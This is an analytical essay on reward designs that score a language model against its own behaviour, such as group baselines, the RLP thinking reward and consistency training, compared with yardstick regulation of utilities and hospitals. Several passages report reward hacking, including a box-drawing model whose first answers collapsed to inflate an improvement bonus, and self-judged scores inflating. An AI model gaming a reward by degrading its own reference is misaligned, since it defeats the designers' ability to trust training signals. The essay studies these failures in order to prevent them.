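# Grading a Model Against Itself: Self-Derived Reference Standards in Reward Design and Their Collusion Risks

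## What it means to grade a model against itself

A self-derived reference standard comes from an AI model, or from an earlier copy of it, and is used to score that same model during training. The training method compares one piece of the model's behaviour with another, whereas older methods compared it with an answer key or a person's rating. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now learn from such comparisons at several stages of training.

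Suppose a model answers a question twice, once straight away and once after writing out some reasoning (the field calls this thinking), and the training method rewards the model for how much the thinking helped. At the chip maker NVIDIA, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, built a method on this comparison. Their question is the one every language model starts from: which word comes next in a text? The model writes a short thought before it predicts, and earns

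$$r = \log p(\text{next word} \mid \text{text, thought}) - \log \bar{p}(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model, after thinking, gives to the word that actually follows, and $\bar{p}$ is the probability that a slightly older copy of the model gives to the same word without thinking. If the older copy gives the word a probability of 0.2 and thinking raises that to 0.4, the reward is log(0.4/0.2) = log 2, or about 0.69. The reward doubles to log 4 if thinking improves and raises the probability to 0.8, but it also doubles if the probability after thinking stays at 0.4 and the unaided prediction falls to 0.1. The reward is the same in both cases, although the model has become better at predicting text in the first and worse in the second.

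### The vocabulary of training

Most of the methods discussed here belong to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts. In the loop described in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), the model writes several complete attempts at a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes the moves behind the high scores more probable. The model in this role is called the policy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) formally defines as a probability distribution over the possible completions of a prompt.

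The update consists of gradient steps. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In each step, the training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would help or hurt the objective, then moves each one slightly in the direction that helps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training.

A raw score is hard to interpret alone, since a correct answer means more on a problem the model usually fails than on one it always solves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general principle: reward relative to a baseline often serves better than reward by itself. One widely used baseline comes from a group of sampled answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, the policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and answer $i$ with reward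 $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A gradient step then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

When the reference depends on the weights under training, the designer has to decide whether the gradient should act on it. If the objective is $P - R$, performance minus reference, and both terms depend on the same weights, an ordinary gradient step improves it both by raising $P$ and by lowering $R$. A stop-gradient, written sg, keeps the value of $R$ in the calculation but treats it as a constant, so a step on $P - \text{sg}(R)$ is computed only to raise $P$. Programmers call this detaching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists forgetting it among the common bugs. The stop-gradient protects $R$ only within a single step. Each step changes the weights, and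 if the method computes the next value of $R$ from them, $R$ may have risen or fallen as a side effect.

A mode is a way of running one model that yields distinct behaviour. Answering and judging can be two modes of one model, and so can thinking and not thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the second pair in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both modes use the same weights, and their prompts differ by only a few characters. In the non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty block of reasoning, so the model answers directly. On 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the version with 8 billion weights scored 74% with thinking and 17% without.

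### Five kinds of self-derived reference

The standard can come from five places.

- Other samples for the same prompt: the model writes five solutions to one mathematics problem, and each solution's score counts relative to the average of the five.
- Another mode: the model's prediction after thinking counts relative to its prediction without thinking.
- The model's past self: a penalty grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a checkpoint saved before training began.
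- Its answer to a cleaner prompt: the model answers "What is 2 + 2?", and then learns to give the same answer when the user adds a hint that the answer is 5.
- Its own verdict as judge: the model writes a reply, reads a list of criteria, and gives the reply a score from 0 to 5.

Real methods mix them. The reward that Hatamizadeh and colleagues designed compares the model's prediction after thinking with a past self's prediction without thinking. It then compares each thought's reward with the average for a group of thoughts about the same text. The past self is a lagged reference, a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights. After every step, it keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the current model.

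The fourth kind, which includes one form of consistency training, also has a variant in which the second prompt contains extra information instead of being cleaner. Lambert describes how Cursor used this variant to train its coding model, Composer 2.5. The model checks its own attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint wherever it finds one. Training then moves what the model writes without the hint closer to what it would have written with the hint.

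Methods differ a good deal in how much of the reward signal the model supplies. When a program checks five of the model's solutions against the known answer, the scores come from outside, and the model supplies only the baseline, which is the average score of the five. When the model grades its own reply from 0 to 5, it supplies both the reply and the score, and the only facts about the world the score can reflect are those the model has already learned.

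### Why designers use them

Grading a model against itself is attractive first because the model's own outputs cost little. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) call methods that make a model agree with itself scalable and largely label-free, and point to related selection and self-critique steps in the published recipes for well-known models such as Llama and DeepSeek-R1. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. But by Lambert's rule of thumb, data from models have a lot of bias and little noise, the reverse of human data, and collecting more data averages out noise without reducing bias. The reward for useful thinking saves even more money because any text contains its own next word, so Hatamizadeh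 and colleagues could train on ordinary web pages without a program to check answers.

Self-derived references also adjust to difficulty without anyone having to rate the problems. Zhu and colleagues trained with groups of five answers, each right or wrong. The formula above gives a correct answer an advantage of +1.79 if it is the only correct one in its group, and +0.45 if four of the five are correct. A rare success on a hard problem therefore affects the weights about four times as strongly as a routine success on an easy one, and as the model gets better at a problem, the advantage of each correct answer shrinks. When all five answers are correct or all five are wrong, every answer equals the average and the problem contributes nothing, so the adjustment works only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

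A third reason is that the data stay fresh. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which a fixed set of model answers goes out of date. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes the rules for good behaviour but the examples still teach the old ones. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the examples, so imitating them makes a stronger model worse. Answers that the current model has just written avoid the second problem, and they avoid the first to the extent that the model already follows the new rules. However, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training makes existing good behaviour more robust but teaches no new good behaviour, since the target is only what the model would have done with the cleaner prompt.

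### Level and gap

The opening example depended on the distinction between a behaviour's level, which is how good it is in absolute terms, and its gap, which is how far it exceeds its reference. A reward built on the gap does not measure the level. The table shows three ways a gap of 10 points can become 20, using invented percentages of correct answers.

| | With thinking | Without thinking | Gap |
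|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Thinking improves | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The unaided answer gets worse | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Both get worse, the unaided answer faster | 45 | 25 | 20 |

A designer wants the first change and would be alarmed by the last, yet a reward equal to the gap is the same for all three. It can also penalize progress. When Zhu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model in its non-thinking mode, accuracy in that mode rose from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% with thinking. Measured against that score, the gap shrank from 57 points to 31, so a reward equal to the gap would have fallen even though the model had improved.

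The middle case, in which the reference gets worse, has happened in a real training run. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, taught a model to draw a box around part of an object in a picture, such as the handle of a mug. The model gives a first answer, criticises it, and then gives a final answer. The score for a box is its overlap with the correct box, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. To encourage useful self-criticism the researchers added a bonus for improvement, and in one experimental variant that bonus was simply

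$$\max(0,\ \text{final} - \text{first}).$$

The first answers got better for a while, but then their overlap with the correct boxes collapsed towards zero, which left the final answers more room to improve on them.

A stop-gradient would not have helped here, because in this kind of reinforcement learning the reward is already a plain number and no gradient passes through it. The first and final answers are part of the same sampled text. When an output with a poor first answer and a good final one gets a high reward, the gradient step makes the whole output more probable, including the poor first answer, whether or not the model planned it.

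In their full design Mehrab and colleagues changed the bonus to

$$\max(0,\ \text{final} - \max(\text{first},\ b)),$$

where $b$ is the score that a strong outside model achieved on the same picture, computed and stored before training. They also paid for the quality of the first answer directly. Once the first answer falls below $b$, making it worse no longer increases the bonus at all, and with this version the collapse did not occur. The stored score $b$ is an anchor: evidence in the training signal that the model's own behaviour cannot move. A correct answer is an anchor too, and so is a frozen checkpoint, even though the checkpoint began as the model itself. Since the collapse comes from one variant of one system, it establishes that a gap reward can destroy its own reference and leaves open how often that happens.

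Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method is less exposed to this route. Its gradient steps act on the words of the thought, and the unaided prediction comes from a separate, lagged copy, so no step directly rewards a bad unaided prediction. But the lagged copy follows the current weights, which also determine how the model predicts without a thought. Whether training on thoughts changes the unaided prediction has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be determined from the form of the reward.

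### A comparison from economics

Performance and reference can therefore move together away from what the designer wants while the score stays good. This report calls that joint drift, whether or not it is intended. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes a case in which one model both writes and judges, and its internal scores inflate as its output departs from the real goal. Other self-derived standards work as their designers hoped. Africa and Mani found both results in one study, where training for self-agreement mostly reduced the exploitation of flawed tests but mostly increased agreement with users' mistakes. The question is then which designs keep the standard from drifting with the performance it is meant to measure.

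Economists have studied a closely related question since Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a regulated monopoly receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. The regulator, like the designer of a training method, wants improvement without knowing in advance how much is possible, and so takes the standard from the performance of others. Economists have also studied how such schemes fail, for instance when firms collude by jointly choosing worse performance to lower the standard each of them faces.

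The analogy between regulated firms and modes of a model could fail in some obvious ways. Regulated firms can have separate owners, each protecting its own profit, whereas two modes of a model share one set of weights and have no profits. A firm also chooses its effort, while gradient steps change a model in whatever way the reward favours. A theorem about firms may therefore hold for one kind of self-derived reference and fail for another, so each of its conditions has to be checked against how the training method works.

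## Yardstick competition and the conditions it depends on

A water company or a regional electricity network usually has no competitor, because a second set of pipes or cables would cost too much to build. A public regulator therefore limits what the company may charge. The company knows much better than the regulator how cheaply it could operate, which undermines the two simplest ways of setting the price.

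Under cost-plus pricing, the regulator allows a price that covers what the firm spent. The firm then has no reason to spend less, since every dollar it saves on a unit lowers its price by a dollar. *On the optimality of the yardstick regulation* (Bisceglia, Cellini and Grilli, 2019) finds that a firm under pure cost reimbursement invests nothing in lowering its costs.

The alternative is a fixed price cap, which stays the same whatever the firm spends. The firm then keeps every dollar it saves, but the regulator has to choose the cap. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003) points out that the result is inefficient unless the cap happens to equal the efficient price. A cap that is too high leaves the firm with large profits and costs above the efficient level. The regulator lacks the knowledge it would need to choose the right cap.

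### Shleifer's rule

Shleifer proposed replacing the unknown number with something the regulator can observe, the costs of other firms. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, set out the mechanism for $n$ identical firms, each the only supplier in its own market. Customers in each market buy $Q(p)$ units at price $p$. A firm that wants to bring its unit cost down to $c$ must spend $F(c)$ on efficiency, and a lower $c$ requires a larger $F(c)$. The regulator knows neither function. It sees only each firm's actual unit cost $c_i$ and actual spending $F_i$, and it sets

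$$p_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j, \qquad T_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} F_j.$$

Here $p_i$ is firm $i$'s price, and $T_i$ is a lump sum that the regulator pays towards the firm's spending on efficiency. Both are leave-one-out references, meaning averages over the other firms that exclude the firm in question. Firm $i$'s profit is

$$(p_i - c_i)\,Q(p_i) - F(c_i) + T_i.$$

Neither $p_i$ nor $T_i$ contains anything that firm $i$ chooses. All it can do for its profit is to make its own total cost, $c_i Q(p_i) + F(c_i)$, as small as possible, so it cuts its unit cost until

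$$Q(p_i) = -F'(c_i).$$

The left side is what the firm saves by cutting its unit cost by a dollar, and the right side is what it must spend to make that cut. A firm that sells 1,000 units saves $1,000 from a one-dollar cut, so it will spend up to $1,000 to achieve it.

Because the firms are identical, there is an outcome in which they all have the same cost $c$. The average of the others' costs then equals each firm's own cost, every price equals $c$, and the condition becomes $Q(c) = -F'(c)$. A planner who knew both functions would choose this outcome. Armstrong and Sappington give it as the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which all firms make the same choice and none can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each firm breaks even because $T_i$ equals what it spent. A firm that did less to cut its costs would make a loss, which keeps costs down even though customers cannot switch supplier.

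### Two firms with numbers

Potters and colleagues adapted the model for a laboratory experiment with two firms. Each sells $34 - p/2$ units at price $p$. In place of the spending $F(c)$, their version has a benefit of slack, $40c - c^2$, which stands for how much easier life is for managers who don't have to keep costs down. It grows until the unit cost reaches 20. A firm's payoff is its profit plus this benefit:

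$$V_i = (p_i - c_i)\left(34 - \frac{p_i}{2}\right) + 40c_i - c_i^2.$$

Customers and firms together do best when price equals cost and cost is at the level where managers gain as much from a little more slack as customers lose. The managers' gain from one more unit of cost is $40 - 2c$, and the customers' loss is the quantity they buy, $34 - c/2$. Setting the two equal gives $c = 4$. Each firm then has a payoff of 144, all of it from slack.

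Under cost-plus pricing, the price always equals the firm's own cost, so profit is zero and the managers choose the most comfortable cost, 20, which is far above the efficient cost of 4. Under a fixed cap $p$, the firm's best choice is a cost of $3 + p/4$, which is efficient only if the regulator sets the cap at 4. With a cap of 12, the firm's cost is 6 and it earns 6 on every unit.

Now let each firm's cap be the other firm's cost, so that $p_i = c_j$. Firm $i$ treats $c_j$ as given, and its payoff is highest where

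$$-\left(34 - \frac{c_j}{2}\right) + 40 - 2c_i = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_i = 3 + \frac{c_j}{4}.$$

This is the same formula as under the fixed cap, with the rival's cost in place of the regulator's guess. If both firms start at a cost of 20 and each repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's last cost, their costs fall to 8, then 5, then 4.25, and settle at 4. The regulator reaches the right price without knowing demand or the benefit of slack.

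A small change to the rule spoils the result. Suppose that both firms face the same cap, the average of their two costs. This is an inclusive reference, since each firm's own cost is part of it. The payoff becomes

$$V_i = \frac{c_j - c_i}{2}\left(34 - \frac{c_i + c_j}{4}\right) + 40c_i - c_i^2,$$

and its derivative with respect to $c_i$ is $23 - \tfrac{7}{4}c_i$. It is zero at $c_i = 92/7$, or about 13.1, whatever the other firm does. (Potters and colleagues print a best response that varies slightly with the other firm's cost, but it leads to the same equilibrium.) A firm that lets its cost rise by a dollar now gets 50 cents back in a higher price, so it pays for only half of its own slack. Each firm's payoff rises from 144 to 353, and customers pay more than three times the efficient price.

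The damage shrinks as the group grows, because each of $n$ firms gets back only $1/n$ of any increase in its cost. The same calculation gives an equilibrium cost of 8 for five firms and about 4.2 for a hundred.

### Paying hospitals by the average

Shleifer's practical example is Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, describes how the government changed Medicare's hospital payments in 1983, after two decades of spending growth about six times as fast as that of consumer prices. Until then, Medicare had reimbursed hospitals afterwards for their reasonable charges, a form of cost-plus. Under the new scheme, hospitals receive a flat rate for each admission, which depends on the patient's diagnostic group and follows the national average cost of treating that group.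 A hospital that treats a patient for less than the rate keeps the difference. If costs fall across hospitals, the average falls and taxpayers get the saving.

The scheme departs from the theory in two ways. The reference is inclusive, since Medicare's average includes the hospital it pays, but with 1,000 hospitals in the average, a dollar of extra cost would raise a hospital's own rate by only a tenth of a cent. Hospitals also aren't identical. The diagnostic groups allow for differences in patients, and further adjustments allow for local wages and whether the hospital is urban or rural. Shleifer's mechanism extends to such differences if the regulator can observe them.

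### Five premises

The mechanism gives the efficient result only on certain conditions:

1. A firm cannot move its own yardstick.
2. The firms are comparable, or the regulator can observe how they differ.
3. The firms choose separately.
4. The regulator keeps to the rule that it announced.
5. Measured cost is what matters, and firms do not reduce it by sacrificing quality.

Premise 1 can fail even when the formula leaves out a firm's own cost. Armstrong and Sappington consider spillovers, where one firm's spending also lowers other firms' costs. Suppose a firm develops a better way to find leaks, which lowers its own unit cost by a dollar and, once other firms copy it, theirs by 50 cents. The firm's price is the average of the other firms' costs, so it falls by 50 cents and the firm keeps only half of what it saved. This weakens its incentive as much as an average of two firms' costs that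 includes its own.

A firm can also influence its yardstick over time. Regulators often use past cost data, and Bisceglia and colleagues cite an argument by Meya (2015) that a firm can then change its future price by affecting what other firms do now. In Bisceglia and colleagues' model, firms invest in efficiency continuously. Shleifer's rule produces the efficient path if the firms start out alike and each fixes its plan at the beginning. If they instead keep adjusting to one another's current costs, none of the model's equilibria is efficient throughout. Bisceglia and colleagues still expect yardstick prices to do better than no regulation.

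Premise 2 is fragile because a difference that the regulator misses looks like good or bad management. Suppose, in the two-firm example, that hilly country adds 6 to the second firm's unit cost whatever its managers do. The efficient costs are then 4 for the first firm and 12 for the second. If the regulator doesn't know about the hills and sets each firm's price at the other's cost, the firms end up at 5.6 and 10.4. The first firm is slack but earns 4.8 per unit, while the second cuts costs more than it should and loses 4.8 per unit. Even if the regulator knows the figure and adjusts the prices by 6, the costs are 4.4 and 11.6 rather than 4 and 12, because the hills also change how much cost cutting is worth doing. Armstrong and Sappington therefore conclude that a regulator of unlike firms needs detailed knowledge of their differences, which is much of what the yardstick was supposed to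 replace.

The problem persists in practice. The consultancy Oxera (2018) notes that after two decades of regulation, the costs of firms under yardstick competition still differed more than observers might have expected, with electricity distributors a clear case. The gaps could come from noise in the regulator's data and models, or from real differences in the companies' operating conditions.

Armstrong and Sappington describe a scheme that, in theory, requires much less similarity between firms. Each of two firms reports whether its cost is high or low. A firm that reports a high cost receives a bonus if the other also reports a high cost, and pays a penalty if the other reports a low one. As long as their costs are correlated, a low-cost firm knows that the other's cost is probably low too, so it expects to lose money by exaggerating. In principle even a slight correlation is enough, but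 weaker correlations require larger penalties, which become unworkable if firms dislike risk or cannot pay.

The objection to premise 3 is that firms can do better by not competing. In the two-firm example, a firm that alone raises its cost from 4 to 5 reduces its payoff from 144 to 143, but if both firms do it, each gets 175. A leave-one-out reference removes the incentive to raise costs alone but not the incentive to do so jointly. The Dutch energy regulator acknowledged this in 2001, in a comparison of yardstick schemes that Potters and colleagues quote. It said that keeping a supplier's own performance out of its yardstick removes its individual incentive for manipulation, while suppliers "as a group" still have one. Armstrong and Sappington assume that firms do not collude when they derive the efficient result. When firms meet repeatedly, the theory permits both collusion and competition,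 so whether they manage to collude is an empirical question.

The case against premise 4 concerns timing. Shleifer's regulator announces the rule before the firms respond. Suppose instead that a firm spends $10 million on equipment that will save it $15 million, and the regulator sets the price afterward. A regulator with a good yardstick can tell how low the firm's costs now are and lower the price until the whole $15 million has gone to customers. The firm loses its $10 million, so a firm that expects this will not buy the equipment. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) shows that yardstick competition may for this reason discourage investment that would have made efficient operation possible. It can even be best to limit what the regulator knows, because a regulator who is unsure of a firm's costs has to leave it some profit, which repays the investment.

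Sobel's result has limits. Dalen (1998), in *Yardstick Competition and Investment Incentives*, also studies a regulator who cannot commit before the firms invest, and finds that yardsticks strengthen the incentive for firm-specific investment, compared with regulating each firm on its own. The two results are compatible because when an investment lowers only one firm's cost, the regulator can learn little about it from the other firms' costs. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, conclude from Sobel and Dalen that the regulator achieves the fully efficient outcome only by committing to the scheme before the firms invest. Le Lannier (2009), in *Contractual Design and Renegotiation*, observes that the theoretical models all assume perfect commitment, while in reality the parties to yardstick schemes sometimes renegotiate. A related problem, the ratchet effect,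 arises when a regulator tightens the standard after every good year.

Premise 5 is the one that worried doctors. A hospital paid a flat rate per admission can save money by working more efficiently or by sending patients home too early, and its accounts don't show which it did. Armstrong and Sappington make the general point that a firm under a price cap pays the full cost of better service but can't charge what the improvement is worth to customers. A hospital does have one reason to maintain quality, because Medicare pays for each patient and a good reputation attracts more of them. Tangerås notes that this incentive is weak for services such as delivering babies and treating broken legs at a regional hospital, where patients will come anyway.

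Early evidence suggested less harm than had been feared. Tangerås reports that the average hospital stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that hospitals were discharging sicker people. A 1991 survey of the research found little direct, generalizable evidence of a decline in care. These findings are inconclusive, because the fall in stays includes three years before the scheme began, and in 2002 Tangerås could still find no systematic comparison of quality across hospitals and over time. He argues that a scheme that rewards only low cost would lead to the right level of quality only by coincidence.

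One remedy is to pay for quality as well. In Tangerås's 2002 model, a regulator who designs the whole contract optimally gets both lower costs and more spending on quality from regional monopolies by using a yardstick. The yardstick reduces the profit that firms earn from their private knowledge, which makes quality cheaper to buy. *Yardstick Competition and Quality* (Tangerås 2009) models two firms with a quality indicator that the regulator can verify, and finds that spending on quality can rise or fall when yardstick competition begins. The direction depends on the relative likelihood of the firms' productivity levels, not on how far apart those levels are. The regulator can implement the scheme with payments that depend linearly on the gap between the firms' costs and on measured quality. However, a firm can still neglect any aspect of quality that the indicator omits.

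### Questions for a training signal

When a training method scores a model against its own behaviour, each premise becomes a question about how that method works:

1. Can a training step that changes the model's performance also change the reference, either because the reference includes that performance or because both come from the same weights?
2. Are the behaviours under comparison attempts at equally hard tasks, or does the designer at least know how much harder one is than the other?
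3. If one set of weights produces both the performance and the reference, does anything in training stop them from getting worse together when that would raise the reward?
4. Does the standard stay as the designer set it, or does the method tighten it as the model improves and so take away the reward for improving?
5. Does the score cover everything the designer cares about, or can the model raise it by giving up something that nobody measures?

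## References that cancel out and references that change what is rewarded

Shleifer's mechanism requires that a firm cannot influence its own yardstick. A common reference in training is the average score of several answers to the same prompt. One model writes all the answers, so it can influence the average, but this is harmless because the average drops out of the expected training step. A few lines of algebra show why, and also show which references do not drop out.

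### Why a baseline drops out

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and let $R(y)$ be that answer's reward. Training tries to raise the average reward, $J = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of $J$ is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the score of the answer, the direction in which moving the weights makes $y$ more probable. A training program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers and averaging their scores, each weighted by the answer's reward.

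Now subtract a number $b$ from every reward. If $b$ does not depend on which answer the model happened to sample, the expected gradient changes by minus

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Giving every answer the same bonus cannot make any of them more probable, because probabilities always sum to 1. Han and Hu (2026) prove this in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* and show that this shared bonus, or baseline, may be random and may depend on the prompt. It may also depend on the model's other answers to that prompt, because the program samples those separately.

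The baseline does change the noise. Suppose the model picks one of two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 11 and 10, and a certain weight has a score of +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, a single sample moves the weight by either +5.5 or −5, and the average move is +0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, the move is +0.25 whichever answer comes up. Any other baseline gives the same average with more noise.

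A firm whose yardstick becomes more generous keeps the extra money, so firms have a joint interest in high costs. A policy keeps no such gain when its baseline falls. Each answer's advantage is its gap from the baseline, and the baseline falls if all the model's answers get worse, but the expected training step still points towards higher $R$.

### Counting an answer in its own average

Take a group of four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The inclusive mean is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. With a leave-one-out mean, the correct answer faces three answers that average 0, for an advantage of 1. Each wrong answer faces an average of one third, for an advantage of −0.33. The inclusive advantages are all exactly three quarters of the leave-one-out ones. For a group of $G$ answers,

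$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\Big).$$

The inclusive mean violates the condition in the proof because it contains the reward of the answer being judged, but this only shortens every step by the same factor. Han and Hu note that the learning rate, which sets the step length, absorbs this in practice, and *Le Critique* (2026) calls the bias "luckily not too problematic" for the same reason. When answers are either right or wrong, *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives an expected step of $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the success rate.

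An inclusive average pushed the two regulated firms from a cost of 4 to a cost of 13.1 because it halved what a firm gained from a cost cut but left the benefit of slack unchanged. If it had halved both, the firms would have settled at 4 again. In training, the subtraction applies to the whole reward, so all its parts shrink in the same proportion and the trade-offs between them don't change.

The regulator's problem returns if the designer adds a term outside the subtraction, commonly a penalty for moving away from an earlier checkpoint. With two answers per group, an inclusive mean gives the reward half as much weight relative to that penalty as a leave-one-out mean would. The two firms are in the same position. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) similarly points out that normalization in the full GRPO formula rescales a penalty built into the reward but not one added afterwards.

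### Dividing by the spread

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group of four, the standard deviation is 0.5 (in the version that divides by $G-1$), so the advantages become 1.5 and −0.5. Dividing the leave-one-out advantages by their own standard deviation gives the same values. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that the two always match after this division, so the choice between the two means makes no difference.

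Dividing rewards by their spread does change what training optimizes. Rewards vary most on prompts where the model succeeds half the time and least where it nearly always succeeds or fails, so the division gives extra weight to the extremes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, with large groups, training maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the probability of success on a prompt. Suppose a change in the weights would raise success on a hard problem from 1% to 2% and lower it on a medium one from 50% to 48%. Average success would fall by half a percentage point, but training would still favour the change because the arcsine measure would rise by 0.083 on the hard problem and fall by only 0.040 on the medium one.

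This measure still increases with $p$, so the model never benefits from failing at a problem for its own sake. But how much improvement on one problem counts relative to another has changed, which may also change the style of the answers. Zhu and colleagues found that correct answers with larger advantages tended to look more like the model's thinking mode. This is an association across groups, since the size of a correct answer's advantage depends only on how many other answers in its group were correct.

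### Paying for useful thoughts

RLP, the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, subtracts the lagged copy's unaided prediction and then the average reward for the group of thoughts.

In their main setup, the training program picks one random position in each document, and the model writes 16 thoughts there, each up to 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The program computes a reward for each thought, subtracts the group's inclusive mean and multiplies by $G/(G-1)$, which undoes the shrinkage described above. This setup omits the usual direct training on next-word prediction.

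The lagged copy starts identical to the model and then follows it slowly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use the lag "to mitigate reward hacking", in which a model earns high rewards for behaviour that the designer did not want. They argue that a frozen copy would end up too different from the evolving model for a fair comparison, while a copy without any lag would let the reward collapse towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

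After 250 million tokens of RLP, a 12-billion-weight NVIDIA model that had already seen 19.8 trillion tokens averaged 61.32% on a set of mathematics and science tests. The same model averaged 42.81% after ordinary training on the full 20 trillion. RLP raised the average of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights from 30.32% to 36.03%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.85%. In another comparison, ordinary training got 35 times as much text, to match the computation RLP uses to write thoughts, and still finished about five points behind.

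The larger model's 18.5-point lead from RLP shrank to 2.8 points (68.09% against 65.31%) after the versions with and without RLP went through the same further training on worked solutions and checked answers. Much of what RLP added was evidently ability that the usual later stages bring out anyway. Before those stages, the effect was also uneven. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 54% to 79%, but the score on a set of competition problems fell from 71% to 57%.

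### The unaided prediction cancels

Write $S_i$ for the log-probability of the next word after thought $i$, and $B$ for the lagged copy's log-probability of the same word without a thought. The reward is $r_i = S_i - B$. All 16 thoughts in a group concern the same text and the same next word, so $B$ is one number for the whole group, and

$$r_i - \bar r = (S_i - B) - (\bar S - B) = S_i - \bar S.$$

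The unaided prediction cancels out at every step. This is stronger than the general result about baselines, which holds only on average.

The published pseudocode confirms that $B$ cannot vary within a group, because the program computes it once per text and updates the lagged copy only after the model's own weights have changed. Everything after the subtraction uses only the advantages, and the researchers set the weight of the one optional extra term, a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, to zero. In an example from their appendix, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, and advantages of −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. If the lagged copy had been much worse at this word, with a log-probability lower by 1, the rewards would be 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, but the advantages would be the same.

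The lag therefore cannot mitigate reward hacking in the algorithm as published. A frozen copy, a copy with no lag, or no copy at all would produce the same training steps. The feared collapse of the reward towards zero would also do no damage, because only differences in reward between thoughts affect the weight updates. Hatamizadeh and colleagues are right that the model cannot game the objective by degrading its unaided prediction. They argue that the model itself would have to get worse first and would lose reward for it, but the simpler reason is that the unaided prediction has no effect on the advantages. For the same reason, the advantages would not reflect any harm that training on thoughts did to the model's unaided predictions through the shared weights.

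One of their experiments seems to contradict this. They trained the small model with four settings for the share of old weights that the lagged copy keeps at each step, and got average scores of 38.82, 39.21, 39.54 and 39.20, against 34.03 before training. They describe this as a clear peak at the third setting, 0.999. But if their code matches their pseudocode, the four runs differed only by chance, which could easily produce a spread of 0.7 points with one reported result per setting. Training again without the lagged copy would settle the matter. If the scores did not drop, removing the copy would also save the memory and computation that a second model needs.

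None of this undermines the benchmark gains. RLP in effect rewards the model for how well it predicts the actual next word after thinking. The lagged copy has no influence on what the model learns, but it is still useful for measurement, because researchers can use the average reward to see how much thinking helps.

### When the reference stays in

The reference cancels out only if it does not depend on what the model samples and is simply subtracted from the score. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the reference $B$ is first 0.5 and then 0.3. The table shows each answer's advantage over the group mean under four ways of combining score and reference into a reward.

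| Reward | Advantages when $B = 0.5$ | Advantages when $B = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, $S - B$ | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 |
| Clipped difference, $\max(0, S - B)$ | 0.2, 0, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.28, 0.08, −0.13, −0.23 |
| Threshold, 1 if $S > B$ | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 |
| Ratio, $S / B$ | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 1, 0.33, −0.33, −1 |

With a threshold, changing only the reference switches the third answer from discouraged to encouraged. A ratio keeps the order of the answers but gives more weight to prompts where the reference is weak. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove this effect. RLP avoids it because its reward is the logarithm of a ratio, which is a difference of logarithms.

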